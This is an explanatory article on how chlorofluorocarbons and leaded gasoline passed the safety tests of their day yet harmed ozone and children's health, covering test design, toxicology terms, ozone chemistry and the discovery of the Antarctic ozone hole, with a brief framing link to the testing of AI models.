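# Harms that safety tests did not measure: chlorofluorocarbons, leaded gasoline and the testing of AI

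## What does it mean to pass a safety test and still do harm?

A safety test checks for particular kinds of harm, so a product can pass every test that manufacturers and governments apply and still injure people or the environment in some other way. Two well-documented examples come from American industrial chemistry in the 1920s and 1930s. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic gases of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, replaced poisonous and flammable gases in refrigerators and later damaged the ozone layer. Tetraethyl lead, an additive that made gasoline engines run smoothly, spread lead through the air and harmed children's brains for decades. The same question now applies to AI models, which developers test before release, mostly for dangers that are already on a list.

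### Two products and their inventor

Thomas Midgley Jr. (1889–1944) directed the searches that led to both leaded gasoline and CFC refrigerants. He was a mechanical engineer whose formal training in chemistry amounted to two survey courses, according to Invention & Technology's *Thomas Midgley And The Law Of Unintended Consequences*. In 1916 he joined the Ohio laboratory of Charles Kettering, later the head of research at General Motors. His colleague Carroll Hochwalt prepared and tested the first sample of tetraethyl lead, and the chemist Albert Henne made the new refrigerant with Midgley. Midgley then took executive posts in the companies that sold the results, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation and Kinetic Chemicals. He died thirty years before chemists reported that CFCs threaten ozone.

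Thomas Midgley's answer to engine knock was tetraethyl lead. In a knocking engine, the pressure in the cylinder jumps after the spark lights the fuel, and the engine pings, overheats and responds sluggishly. Knock gets worse with compression, so it limited how powerful and economical an engine could be. Midgley's group found several substances that stopped it, but iodine cost too much, and aniline and tellurium compounds stank. In December 1921 the group tried tetraethyl lead and found that one part in 1,360 parts of gasoline was enough. Leaded gasoline went on sale in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923, and by the end of the 1930s close to 80 percent of American gasoline contained tetraethyl lead. The United States began to phase it out in the mid-1970s and the European Union banned it in 2000, as Edelmann recounts in *The life and legacy of Thomas Midgley Jr* (2016).

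CFCs made home refrigerators safer. Refrigerators of the 1920s ran on ammonia, sulfur dioxide or methyl chloride. All three are poisonous, and some can burn or explode, so a leak could kill. In 1928 Kettering asked Midgley for something better. Midgley noticed that among the known refrigerants, flammability fell from left to right across the periodic table and toxicity fell from bottom to top. Both trends led him to fluorine, which chemists feared because many of its compounds are poisonous. He and Henne chose dichlorodifluoromethane, or CFC-12, which became famous under the brand name Freon. At a meeting of the American Chemical Society in 1930, Midgley inhaled the vapour and breathed it out over a candle, which went out. Within five years Frigidaire and other manufacturers had sold more than 8 million refrigerators that used it, according to Invention & Technology's *Freon* (2010).

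Kettering still described the gas as "altogether without harmful effects on man or animals" in his *Biographical Memoir of Thomas Midgley, Jr* (1947). This was a fair report of what the animal tests had found, but it was false as a statement about the gas. The other terms used in this field help to show where test findings differ from a substance's actual effects.

### Hazard, dose, endpoint and channel

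Toxicologists separate hazard from risk. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *IRIS Glossary* defines a hazard as a potential source of harm and risk as the probability that exposure will lead to adverse effects. A drum of tetraethyl lead is a serious hazard but poses little risk while it stays sealed. IUPAC, the international body that standardises chemical terms, defines *hazard* more broadly, to cover harm to the environment as well as to organisms, from production through use to disposal.

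The dose is the amount of a substance that gets into the body and can act there. Exposure is acute if it lasts 24 hours or less. EPA calls it chronic if it recurs over more than about a tenth of a lifespan, which for a person means seven or eight years. The same element can have very different effects in acute and chronic exposure. When workers at a New Jersey plant took in concentrated tetraethyl lead in October 1924, they became violently delirious and five of them died within days. A child who takes in traces of lead from traffic for years has no such symptoms, and the damage can be seen only if somebody measures the child's intelligence and compares it with other children's.

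An endpoint is the specific effect that a safety test measures, such as death, a birth defect or a loss of IQ points. A test battery is the fixed set of tests that a product must pass to be considered safe. People usually build a battery around problems they already know about, as the US Bureau of Mines did when it studied CFC-12 at Midgley's suggestion. In *Toxicity of Dichloro-Difluoro Methane*, Sayers, Yant and colleagues (1930) wrote that because the new refrigerant was meant to reduce health and explosion hazards, those two got "primary attention". The Bureau thus focused on the known faults of the refrigerants that CFC-12 would replace, ammonia and methyl chloride.

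To tell whether a product has an effect, an investigator also needs a baseline, the level that counts as normal or unexposed. In an experiment, the control group provides it. Outside the laboratory, a baseline is harder to find because human activity may already have changed what looks normal. EPA therefore distinguishes natural background levels from those created by widespread human sources such as cars. An investigator who uses air full of exhaust as the natural baseline will underestimate the contamination.

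The baseline used to judge children's blood lead can shift. Exposure is usually measured in micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL). Since 2021, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has used a reference value of 3.5 µg/dL for children, or roughly one part of lead in 30 million parts of blood by weight. It bases this value on the 97.5th percentile among American children aged one to five. A child above it has more lead than nearly all other children, but the value does not mark the point where harm begins. A child below it may still be harmed, since there is no known safe level, according to *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value* (2021). Because the value is based on a percentile, it also depends on the population's exposure. If every child's blood lead doubled, a newly calculated reference value would double too, and the same small share of children would exceed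 it.

The last term is the channel of harm, the causal route from a product to the damage it does. Leaded gasoline harms children when lead from exhaust gets into air and dust, then into their blood and brains. CFCs cause harm by depleting the ozone layer, a region of the upper atmosphere where ozone, a molecule of three oxygen atoms, blocks most of the sun's high-frequency ultraviolet light. When ozone is lost, more of this light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, the chemists who described the danger in 1974, estimated that a 5 percent loss of ozone would eventually cause 40,000 additional cases a year in the United States, according to Invention & Technology.

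A channel of harm is unmeasured if no test in the battery covers it, whether or not anyone had thought of it. The channel through the ozone layer fits toxicology particularly poorly. The EPA defines exposure as contact between an agent and the outer boundary of an organism, but a person can develop skin cancer because of CFCs without ever coming into contact with the gas.

### What a test result covers

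A test result holds for the endpoint, dose, duration, place and population that the investigators examined. It may still be a good guide to other conditions, but someone has to justify applying it to them.

Underwriters' Laboratories, an American product-testing organisation, exposed guinea pigs in a chamber, 12 at a time, to a set concentration of a refrigerant. The investigators removed three animals after five minutes, half an hour, one hour and two hours, then observed them or examined their organs over the following days. CFC-12 caused no injury in two hours even when it made up 20 percent of the air. Sulfur dioxide caused death or serious injury within five minutes at 1 percent or less. According to the review *Fluorocarbon Toxicity* (1967), the test's designers were thinking of the short, heavy exposure that a householder, a repairman or a firefighter might have.

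Suppose a refrigerator leaks a kilogram of CFC-12 overnight into a closed kitchen of 30 cubic metres. The gas takes up about 0.2 cubic metres, or 0.7 percent of the air, which is a thirtieth of the concentration that the guinea pigs survived. Nobody in the family is ill the next morning, so the test was right about the danger it was designed to measure.

When someone opens a window, the gas escapes outdoors. It is so stable that it does not break down in the lower air, and over the following years some of it drifts up to the stratosphere. There ultraviolet light splits it and frees chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. One kilogram destroys too little ozone for anyone to detect, but the loss becomes detectable when millions of refrigerators leak and people use the spray cans that manufacturers began filling with CFCs after the Second World War. The damage harms people in other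 places years later, including some who never owned a refrigerator.

A larger or longer version of the guinea pig study would still have missed the harm to ozone, because a chamber with animals in it does not contain a stratosphere. The study was also weak as a test of injury to guinea pigs, since only three animals in each group breathed the gas for the full two hours. If the true chance of injury is p, all three escape with probability (1 − p)³, which is still 5 percent when p is 0.63. Three healthy guinea pigs, taken alone, therefore cannot rule out a gas that injures more than half of the animals that breathe it. With 300 healthy animals, the same calculation lowers the upper limit on p to about 1 percent, which is far more precise but still applies only to guinea pigs.

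Safety margins do not help much either. When EPA derives a safe dose from an experiment, it generally applies tenfold factors to allow for differences between animals and people, for differences among people, and for studies shorter than a lifetime. These factors are sensible, but each adjusts the dose for an effect already measured. The workplace limits for CFC-12 show that a stricter limit for one effect may not protect against another. A 1945 proposal would have allowed 100,000 parts per million (10 percent) in workplace air. Hygienists later cut the limit to 1,000, on the principle that good engineering should keep any contaminant below that level, as *Fluorocarbon Toxicity* explains. The new limit was a hundred times stricter but did not protect the ozone layer, because a workshop could meet it by blowing the gas outdoors.

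The harm from lead would have been easier to find than the harm from chlorofluorocarbons, because it occurs inside the body, where toxicologists were already looking. A study that measured intelligence instead of poisoning, in a younger population, at a smaller dose and over a longer period, could in principle have found it. This would have been the same kind of study that toxicologists were already doing, though slow, expensive and perhaps beyond anyone's means in the 1920s.

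A test result also depends on the sample. Only one of the first three or four small batches of CFC-12 spared the test animals. The others contained an unsuspected impurity that quickly killed them. Kettering thought it lucky that the harmless batch came first, since Midgley might otherwise have given up on the compound. A result depends, too, on the use that the testers have in mind. Midgley developed CFCs for refrigeration, which reuses the gas in a closed circuit, whereas a spray can releases all of it. The toxicity of the gas was the same in both products, but spray cans put far more of it into the atmosphere.

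### Three ways to miss a harm

When a product passes its tests and then does harm, it is tempting to conclude that nobody could have known. Sometimes this is true. But there are three situations that look alike from a distance and call for different remedies:

- Unforeseen: nobody had thought of the channel of harm.
- Foreseen but unmeasured: somebody had thought of the channel, but nobody measured what came through it.
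- Measured but misjudged: somebody did measure it, and either the result was wrong or the people in charge set it aside.

If people foresee a harm and do not measure it, the obvious remedy is to run the missing test, which takes money and someone with the authority to insist. If a measurement was wrong or nobody acted on it, the remedy is better instruments, a sounder baseline or judges with no stake in the answer, and more tests would not have helped. Harm through an unforeseen channel is the hardest of the three to prevent. Nobody can commission a test for a harm that no one has thought of, so any protection has to come from methods that do not start from a named harm.

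CFCs are close to a pure case of harm through an unforeseen channel. In 1930 scientists knew little about the ozone layer, and Molina and Rowland published their paper 44 years after the Bureau of Mines report. The claim that nobody had foreseen the harm rests on the lack of any earlier warning, which is weaker evidence than a document would be. But nothing suggests that Midgley or the Bureau had a reason to consider effects on the upper atmosphere.

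The case of lead combines elements of the other two. People had known for centuries that lead is a poison, and Midgley took a month off in early 1923 to recover from lead poisoning. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a founder of public health, called tetraethyl lead "a possible risk to the public", so at least one prominent expert had foreseen harm outside the factories. Nobody at the time measured what small doses did to children over the years. Investigators did study leaded gasoline, and in January 1926 a government committee reported mild health effects but judged them too slight to justify a ban, according to Invention & Technology.

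Whether the harm from leaded gasoline was foreseen depends partly on how specifically we describe it. Hamilton foresaw that leaded gasoline might poison members of the public, so in broad terms the harm was foreseen but not measured. But the specific harm of losing a few IQ points, in children with no symptoms, may have been as unforeseen in the 1920s as the damage to the ozone layer. The broad description is more useful for judging what people should have done, because suspecting a risk to the public was already reason enough to keep measuring.

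## What were chlorofluorocarbons tested for, and how did they destroy ozone?

The US Bureau of Mines published its toxicity report on CFC-12 in May 1930, before it had finished the experiments. According to Sayers and colleagues, it was still measuring which combinations of concentration and exposure time killed animals, and how people responded to concentrations in the safe range. The compound's backers had already chosen it for commercial use, based on the Bureau's early results and a preliminary study at another laboratory. Production began that December, according to the reference publisher Salem Press. Midgley had suggested the Bureau's study, arranged Frigidaire's cooperation and advised the investigators as they worked. Robert Kehoe of the University of Cincinnati, a physician who also defended leaded gasoline for decades, and E. R. Hayhurst of Ohio State University helped to plan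 it.

The investigators had good reason to be careful because, as they pointed out, refrigerators and air conditioning were about to expose the public to the vapour of an organic fluorine compound for the first time.

### The animal tests

The Bureau's investigators kept dogs, monkeys and guinea pigs in air containing 20 percent CFC-12 for seven or eight hours a day. J. Wesley Clayton, a toxicologist at DuPont, which made CFCs, reported in *Fluorocarbon Toxicity and Biological Action* (1967) that the dogs and monkeys trembled and staggered. A 1990 review by the International Programme on Chemical Safety (IPCS) adds that the animals salivated and had trouble breathing, but that their tissues showed no changes under the microscope.

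The number of animals that died is less clear. The National Research Council's *Freon 12*, a review for the US Navy, lists exposures of the same three species at 20 percent for 3.5 to 56 days and records "some deaths". The entry relies on Clayton's summary and does not separate the Bureau's animals from any others.

The Bureau's method could also detect harm and distinguish between two closely related gases. In 1932, again at Frigidaire's request, the Bureau tested a second refrigerant, dichlorotetrafluoroethane (CFC-114). Yant (1932), in *RI 3185 Toxicity Of Dichlorotetrafluoroethane*, described its toxicity as very low too. But according to IPCS, all five dogs that breathed it at 20 percent died within three or four days, after tremors and convulsions. At 14 percent, dogs lost coordination at first and then seemed to develop a tolerance.

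Underwriters' Laboratories used much shorter exposures and compared the new gases with refrigerants already used in people's kitchens. *Dichlorodifluoromethane (Freon 12)*, Garcia's review of limits for spacecraft air, gives the results for CFC-12, which the laboratory published in 1933. Guinea pigs breathed concentrations from about 2 to 30 percent for up to two hours. Nothing happened at 5 percent. At 19 percent the animals retched slightly within half an hour, and those exposed for longer also trembled. Near 30 percent they became too weak to walk and eventually could not stand. All appeared to recover within a day.

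The laboratory used such results to grade gases from class 1, the most toxic, to class 6. The table shows each gas's class, taken from *Fluorocarbon Toxicity*, and whether the gas burns.

| Gas | Class | What happened to the guinea pigs | Does it burn in air? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfur dioxide | 1 | Death or serious injury at 0.5–1% in 5 minutes | No |
| Ammonia | 2 | Death or serious injury at 0.5–1% in 30 minutes | Yes, with difficulty |
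| Methyl chloride | 4 | Death or serious injury at 2–2.5% in 2 hours | Yes |
| Carbon dioxide | 5a | Less toxic than class 4, more than class 6 | No |
| Propane | 5b | Less toxic than class 4, more than class 6 | Yes, easily |
| CFC-12 | 6 | No injury at 20% in 2 hours | No |

CFC-12 rated less toxic than carbon dioxide. Propane was nearly as low in toxicity, but it can explode. The retching and trembling at 19 percent did not affect CFC-12's rating because they were temporary, and the scale recorded only death and serious injury.

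The investigators were right about the effects they measured, and later work confirmed their results. The National Research Council puts the concentration of CFC-12 that kills half of a group of animals at more than 50 percent of the air. It also describes a study in which eight men breathed air containing 0.1 percent CFC-12 for eight hours a day, five days a week, for up to four weeks. Physical examinations, blood tests, heart tracings and tests of thinking and movement found no effect of the gas. Rats and mice that breathed 0.5 percent for most of their lives developed no additional cancers, though Garcia cautions that this dose may have been too low to show whether the gas causes cancer. A family that replaced a sulfur dioxide refrigerator with a CFC-12 one was much safer in its kitchen.

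### The effect on the heart

The early tests missed one serious effect inside the body. In 1943 Kehoe let a volunteer breathe air with 11 percent CFC-12, and within about ten minutes the volunteer had an irregular heartbeat and amnesia. Guinea pigs had breathed nearly twice that concentration for two hours without injury. Kehoe's report remained unpublished, according to *Fluorocarbon 12*, a 1984 National Academies review.

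Toxicologists later worked out the cause. CFCs make the heart muscle abnormally sensitive to adrenaline, the hormone the body releases in fright or hard exercise. Clayton reported that by 1967 DuPont's laboratory had found irregular heartbeats in dogs that breathed 0.5 to 1 percent of a related gas, CFC-113, and were then injected with adrenaline. CFC-12 has a weaker effect. The National Research Council reports that at 5 percent it disturbed the heartbeat of 5 out of 12 injected dogs, and at 2.5 percent it affected none of six. Garcia gives limits ten times lower, apparently from the same research. This looks like a misplaced decimal point, since another laboratory needed 8 percent to produce a marked response in half its dogs. Dogs that ran on a treadmill, and so made their own adrenaline, reacted only above 10 percent.

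An ordinary leak does not produce such concentrations, but people reached them by inhaling the contents of spray cans on purpose. The medical examiner of Dallas reported 34 sudden deaths from deliberately inhaling commercial products, and 16 of the deaths involved fluorocarbons. The victims were mostly boys and young men, and their mean age was 18.

A guinea pig resting in a chamber could not have revealed this danger, which requires both a high concentration of the gas and a surge of adrenaline. Longer exposure would have added little. Toxicologists instead added sensitisation of the heart as an endpoint. They give a dog adrenaline while it breathes the gas and watch its heart tracing. Calm (2000), in *Toxicity Data to Determine Refrigerant Concentration Limits*, treats this sensitisation as a main effect to check, along with death and anaesthesia. The added test worked because the harm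 still occurred inside an animal in a laboratory.

### Why CFCs reach the stratosphere

Most gases that people release do not last long in the lower atmosphere. Rain washes out those that dissolve in water. Many others react with the hydroxyl radical (OH), a short-lived fragment of water that pulls hydrogen atoms off other molecules. Sunlight breaks up some of the rest.

The processes that remove many other gases from the lower atmosphere remove very little CFC-12. Each molecule has one carbon atom bonded to two chlorine and two fluorine atoms (CF2Cl2). CFC-12 hardly dissolves in water, so rain and the oceans remove very little of it. It has no hydrogen atom for hydroxyl to take, and taking a chlorine atom instead would need more energy than a collision in cool air supplies.

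Sunlight does not break down CFC-12 in the lower atmosphere because the molecule absorbs appreciably only at wavelengths below roughly 220 nanometres, and oxygen and ozone higher up block that light. Breaking the carbon–chlorine bond takes about 77 kilocalories per mole, by Clayton's figures. Ultraviolet light at 290 nanometres, about the shortest wavelength that reaches the ground, carries about 99, but CFC-12 is transparent to it.

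CFC-12 reaches the ozone layer even though its molecules are about four times as heavy as the average molecule of air. The pure gas sinks to the floor, but once it has mixed with air, winds and turbulence stir it far faster than gravity can separate it, up to heights well above the ozone layer. Within a year or two, it spreads through the lower atmosphere of both hemispheres. Rising air then carries it slowly into the stratosphere, mainly over the tropics, and takes several more years to reach 25 or 30 kilometres.

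At that height, some sunlight between about 175 and 220 nanometres gets through, because oxygen absorbs most strongly below that range and ozone most strongly above it. CFCs absorb light in this range, and in 1974 Molina and Rowland calculated how fast it would split them. At the rate they calculated, a CFC-12 molecule would last about a year if it stayed at 30 kilometres, and about a century at 20 kilometres, where much less of this light arrives. Only a small share of the gas is high enough to be split quickly at any moment, so the average molecule survives for a long time. Molina and Rowland put the atmospheric lifetimes of CFC-12 and its relative CFC-11 between 40 and 150 years. Current estimates are about 100 years for CFC-12 and 50 for CFC-11.

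The light eventually breaks a chlorine atom off the molecule. The remaining fragment reacts with oxygen and soon releases the other chlorine atom.

### How chlorine destroys ozone

Ozone forms when ultraviolet light splits an ordinary oxygen molecule (O2) into two single atoms, and each atom joins another O2 to make O3. Ozone disappears when a single oxygen atom meets an ozone molecule and the two turn into ordinary oxygen. The amount in the layer depends on the balance between these processes. By itself the reaction that removes ozone is slow, but chlorine provides a faster route in two steps:

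Cl + O3 → ClO + O2

ClO + O → Cl + O2

In the first step, a chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and becomes chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the second, a free oxygen atom takes the oxygen from the ClO. The net reaction is O3 + O → 2 O2. The cycle uses up an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom that would probably have formed another. The chlorine atom is a catalyst, so it is left unchanged and can repeat the cycle at once.

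Other reactions can interrupt the cycle. A chlorine atom sometimes reacts with methane instead of ozone and forms hydrogen chloride (HCl), and chlorine monoxide can combine with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate (ClONO2). Neither product destroys ozone. Chemists call them reservoirs because hydroxyl or sunlight later releases their chlorine. The chlorine leaves the stratosphere for good only when air carries it down to where rain can wash it out.

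Before it leaves the cycle for good, one chlorine atom destroys on the order of 100,000 ozone molecules. A kilogram of CFC-12 contains about 16.5 moles of chlorine atoms, enough to destroy nearly 80 tonnes of ozone at that rate. Sunlight keeps making more ozone, so the layer, which holds around three billion tonnes, does not shrink by the full 80 tonnes. But as chlorine builds up, production and destruction balance at a lower level of ozone.

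Molina and Rowland judged the size of the danger by comparing chlorine with nitrogen oxides, which atmospheric chemists already believed limit the amount of ozone through a similar cycle. If industry kept making the two main CFCs at the 1972 rate of about 0.8 million tonnes a year, the stratosphere would eventually receive about 50 million chlorine atoms per second above each square centimetre of the earth's surface. This was about as much as the estimated natural supply of nitrogen oxides, and chlorine monoxide reacts with oxygen atoms six times as fast as nitrogen dioxide does. They also warned that the damage would keep growing for some time after emissions fell, because gas already released would still be rising to the stratosphere.

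They based the whole calculation on reactions between gases, and noted that scientists knew essentially nothing about reactions on the surfaces of particles in the stratosphere. Those surface reactions turned out to matter a great deal over Antarctica.

### Why the worst loss came over Antarctica

The cycle that Molina and Rowland described needs free oxygen atoms, which are plentiful around 40 kilometres up and scarce below 20, especially near the poles, where the sun is low. Chemists therefore expected the largest relative losses to occur high in the stratosphere and to develop gradually. British scientists then reported a deep loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring, which the known reactions could not explain. Most of the loss was at 14 to 20 kilometres, where nearly all the chlorine should have been held in the two reservoirs.

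In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues, Rowland among them, proposed that clouds were setting it free. During the polar night a ring of strong winds isolates the air over Antarctica. Below about −78°C, thin clouds of nitric acid and water form in it, although the stratosphere is normally too dry for clouds. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate hardly react with each other as gases, but on the cloud particles they react quickly:

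HCl + ClONO2 → Cl2 + HNO3

The chlorine molecule (Cl2) escapes into the air, and the nitric acid (HNO3) stays in the particle. Some of the larger particles sink and take their nitrogen with them, leaving less nitrogen dioxide to bind chlorine monoxide back into an inactive form. Chlorine molecules do no damage in the dark, but in spring even weak sunlight splits them into atoms that attack ozone.

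That still left the shortage of free oxygen atoms. Solomon and colleagues suggested a way round it that involved hydrogen compounds. The route that proved to matter most was one that Luisa Molina and Mario Molina worked out in 1987, in which two molecules of chlorine monoxide join into a pair, or dimer:

ClO + ClO → Cl2O2

Cl2O2 + sunlight → 2 Cl + O2

2 Cl + 2 O3 → 2 ClO + 2 O2

Overall, two ozone molecules become three oxygen molecules, and the cycle requires no free oxygen atoms. It does require sunlight, which is why the loss comes in spring and not in the middle of winter. (A related cycle with bromine causes much of the remaining loss.)

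The dimer also explains why the loss is so severe. It forms when two chlorine monoxide molecules meet, so its rate of formation rises with the square of their concentration. The clouds can raise that concentration about a hundredfold, which makes the dimer form about ten thousand times faster. Within weeks, almost all the ozone in some layers is gone. In late spring the air warms, the clouds evaporate and air with more ozone and nitrogen dioxide flows in from outside. The Arctic usually loses much less, because its winters are warmer and fewer of these clouds form.

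Even the chemists who discovered in 1974 that chlorine from chlorofluorocarbons could destroy ozone were surprised by where it did the most damage. Their calculation left out the surfaces on which the decisive reaction takes place.

### The property that passed the tests

CFC-12's chemical stability largely explains both why it did little harm to animals in test chambers and how it reached the stratosphere. A substance usually poisons the body by reacting with something in it. The review *Fluorocarbon Toxicity* calls stability the dominant biological feature of the fluorocarbons and attributes it to the strength of the carbon-fluorine bond. Fluorine also makes it harder for the body's enzymes to strip chlorine from the same molecule. According to Garcia, CFC-12 entered the blood of dogs and rabbits within minutes, and the animals breathed out 98 percent of it within 20 to 50 minutes after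 exposure ended. This protects the animal, but the gas returns to the air unchanged and can still damage the ozone layer.

Of four early refrigerants, the less toxic ones stayed in the air longer. Sulfur dioxide and ammonia attack the lungs because they react readily with wet tissue, and for similar reasons they last only days in the air. Methyl chloride is less toxic and lasts about a year. CFC-12, the least toxic of the four, lasts about a century. Comparing CFC-12 with ammonia and sulfur dioxide by their toxicity to guinea pigs was the right test for someone worried about leaks in kitchens, but it did not measure how long the gases stay in the air, the one respect in which CFC-12 was worse than its rivals.

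A gas can be safe to breathe and still break down quickly in the air. Propane is nearly harmless to breathe, and hydroxyl removes it from the air within weeks, but it failed the requirement that a refrigerant not burn. Burning and attack by hydroxyl both depend on hydrogen atoms that a reaction can remove. By demanding a gas that neither poisons nor burns, Midgley and the testers favoured molecules that react with almost nothing. They did not need one as durable as CFC-12, since some later substitutes contain a hydrogen atom, break down much sooner and are still fairly safe to breathe. In 1930, though, nobody had a reason to prefer a refrigerant that breaks down in the atmosphere.

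### Could anyone have foreseen it in 1930?

Some of the necessary knowledge already existed. Physicists knew about the ozone layer and its effect on ultraviolet light. In 1930 the British mathematician Sydney Chapman published the first theory of how it forms, based on the reactions between oxygen and light described above. Chemists also knew that chlorine destroys ozone. Fritz Weigert had shown in 1907 that ozone mixed with chlorine decomposes in light that chlorine absorbs, and Max Bodenstein and colleagues studied the reaction of the two gases in the dark in 1929. The idea that one chlorine atom could set off many reactions was also familiar. Chemists of the 1920s explained the explosion of hydrogen and chlorine in sunlight by a chain of reactions in which each atom that reacts sets another one free.

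Chapman came close to anticipating how chlorofluorocarbons would destroy ozone. In his 1934 presidential address to the Royal Meteorological Society, he discussed whether someone could make a temporary hole in the ozone layer so that astronomers could observe the stars in ultraviolet light. He pointed out that a catalyst would require much less material than a substance whose molecules each remove only one ozone molecule. But he was thinking of an agent that people would deliberately carry up to the layer, and nothing suggests that he connected the idea with refrigerators.

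To make that connection, a scientist in 1930 would have needed several facts that were not available:

- **Transport.** Some physicists assumed that above about 20 kilometres the air is so still that gases separate by weight. On that view a gas four times as heavy as air would stay low. Rocket flights after the Second World War showed that the air is well mixed up to about 100 kilometres.
- **Light.** Nobody had measured how CFC-12 absorbs light near 200 nanometres, or how much of that light reaches the middle of the stratosphere.
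- **Reaction rates.** Weigert's experiment showed that chlorine destroys ozone in a glass vessel. Whether it matters in the stratosphere depends on how fast ClO reacts with oxygen atoms, and chemists obtained good measurements of this only around 1970.
- **Traces in the air.** In the early 1970s the air contained about 100 molecules of CFC-12 per trillion. No instrument of 1930 could detect so little, and the electron capture detector, which can, dates from the late 1950s.
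- **Scale.** A forecast of the damage would have required a forecast of the spray can.

It would be unreasonable to blame the Bureau of Mines for not working this out. Any one of these gaps would have been enough to prevent it from reaching the conclusion, and even a scientist who guessed right on every point could not have proved it.

The excuse is weaker for the 1960s. By then spray cans had made the release of CFCs routine, and the number of aerosols other than food sprays had doubled in five years, to about 1.45 billion in 1965, according to *Fluorocarbon Toxicity*. Toxicologists had responded by testing each new way people could come into contact with the gas. They fed CFCs to rats, sprayed them into rabbits' eyes and applied them to wounds and burns, which slowed healing. The review ends with a plan for future research, all of it on effects inside mammals: single doses, repeated doses,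 lifetime exposure and how the body handles the compounds. Rocket data and sensitive detectors existed by this time, and chemists had already proposed that traces of hydrogen compounds destroy ozone catalytically. The rate of the key chlorine reaction was still uncertain, but someone asking the right question could have found out that it needed measuring.

Even in 1930, a chemist could have asked where CFCs go after they leak, without considering ozone. CFCs do not burn, barely dissolve in water and react with very little, so the sensible answer would have been that they stay in the air and build up as more leak each year. That answer would not have revealed any harm, but it would have given someone a reason to keep track of them. Molina and Rowland began with a similar question when they set out to calculate what finally removes CFCs from the atmosphere, and the answer led them to the ozone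 layer.

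## How was the damage to the ozone layer found?

The 1974 warning about CFCs and the 1985 report of ozone loss over Antarctica both relied on measurements made by people who were looking for something else.

### Lovelock and the hazy air

James Lovelock, an independent British scientist, invented the electron capture detector. A weak radioactive source inside the detector supplies free electrons, which carry a steady current. Molecules that contain chlorine readily capture electrons, so even a trace of these molecules makes the current drop.

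In the late 1960s Lovelock wanted to know why summer air in the countryside was so often hazy. If the haze came from cities, the air should also contain something that only industry makes. He measured CFC-11, a gas used in spray cans that has no natural source. Hazy air did contain more of it, but to his surprise, clean air off the Atlantic also contained a little. He could not tell whether this gas had blown over from America or was building up everywhere.

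To find out, Lovelock put his detector on the research ship *Shackleton*, which sailed from Britain to Antarctica and back in 1971–72. A government research council had refused him a grant, so he did the work largely at his own expense. The detector found CFC-11 all along the route, averaging about 50 parts per trillion. Lovelock and two colleagues reported this in *Nature* in January 1973 and wrote that the compounds posed "no conceivable hazard". They were interested in the gas because it was inert enough to serve as a tracer for the movement of air and seawater.

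They were right about the risk to anyone breathing the air. The workplace limit for CFC-12, a similar gas, was about 20 million times the concentration of CFC-11 they had found. Lovelock had judged CFC-11 much as the toxicologists had, by its effect on people who inhale it.

### Rowland and Molina ask where the gas goes

Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, heard about Lovelock's first results at a meeting in January 1972 and wondered what eventually happens to a molecule as stable as a CFC. Mario Molina joined him in the autumn of 1973 and chose this question from several that Rowland offered. The amount of CFCs in the air roughly matched the total that industry had ever produced, so nothing near the ground could be removing much of it. The remaining explanation was that ultraviolet light in the stratosphere breaks CFCs apart and frees their chlorine. Only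 then did Molina and Rowland ask what the chlorine would do to ozone.

Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone at the University of Michigan had already worked out the same chlorine cycle while looking for a harm. NASA wanted to know whether hydrogen chloride in the exhaust from its planned space shuttle would affect the stratosphere. Stolarski and Cicerone were thinking of chlorine from rockets and volcanoes, and did not connect the cycle with spray cans.

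### What the forecasts led people to expect

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. Estimates of the eventual global loss kept changing as chemists revised the reaction rates. The US National Academy of Sciences put it at about 7 percent in 1976, about 16 percent in 1979 and 2 to 4 percent in 1984.

Models predicted that total ozone would fall by only about 1 percent per decade in the near term. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), who were members of NASA's satellite ozone team, describe this expectation in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole*. Scientists thought the first sign would appear at an altitude of about 40 kilometres, where ozone varies little naturally. There is not much ozone at that height, so the total would hardly change. Total ozone also varies a lot naturally, and instruments drift, so nobody expected to see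 a decline in it for a decade or longer.

The forecast also affected how scientists judged their instruments. NASA's Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in October 1978, carried two ultraviolet instruments for measuring ozone. Within a year contaminants had settled on their optics, and an international panel concluded that the instruments were no longer suitable for detecting changes as small as the models predicted. Around 1983 the team worked out a correction for the record of total ozone. Even scientists who took the threat seriously were watching for small changes elsewhere, while the change over Antarctica was large enough to detect with much less accuracy.

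### The record from Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey and its predecessor had measured ozone at Halley Bay, on the Antarctic coast, since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, a worldwide programme of observations. Meteorologists were interested in ozone then because it helped them follow the movement of air in the stratosphere. The station used a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares sunlight at pairs of ultraviolet wavelengths, one of which ozone absorbs more strongly than the other. The observer uses the ratio to calculate how much ozone lies overhead, in Dobson units. One unit is a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure, so 300 units is a layer 3 millimetres thick.

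The full readings usually took more than a year to reach Cambridge because they travelled by ship. Jonathan Shanklin, who worked on them there, was the first to plot the lowest spring values over the whole record. According to a reader's comment beneath *What did NASA know?* (2017), an article by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, he was prompted by a public open day and worries about exhaust from the supersonic airliner Concorde. Shanklin has recalled that he hoped to reassure visitors by showing that ozone had not changed. The plot showed that spring ozone had fallen, and convinced his senior colleague Joe Farman that something was happening.

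Farman, Brian Gardiner and Shanklin published their results in *Nature* in May 1985. The average for October at Halley had fallen by a third, from around 300 Dobson units in the early years of the record to about 200 by 1984, and most of the fall had come since the mid-1970s. Halley had lost about 100 units in little more than a decade, whereas a decline of 1 percent per decade would have removed about 3.

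They argued that the cause was chemical, because the winds and temperatures above the station had not shifted over the same years. They plotted the fall in ozone against the rise in CFCs and suggested that the extreme cold made Antarctic air unusually sensitive to chlorine. They were right about the cold and the chlorine, but the main reactions were different from the ones they proposed.

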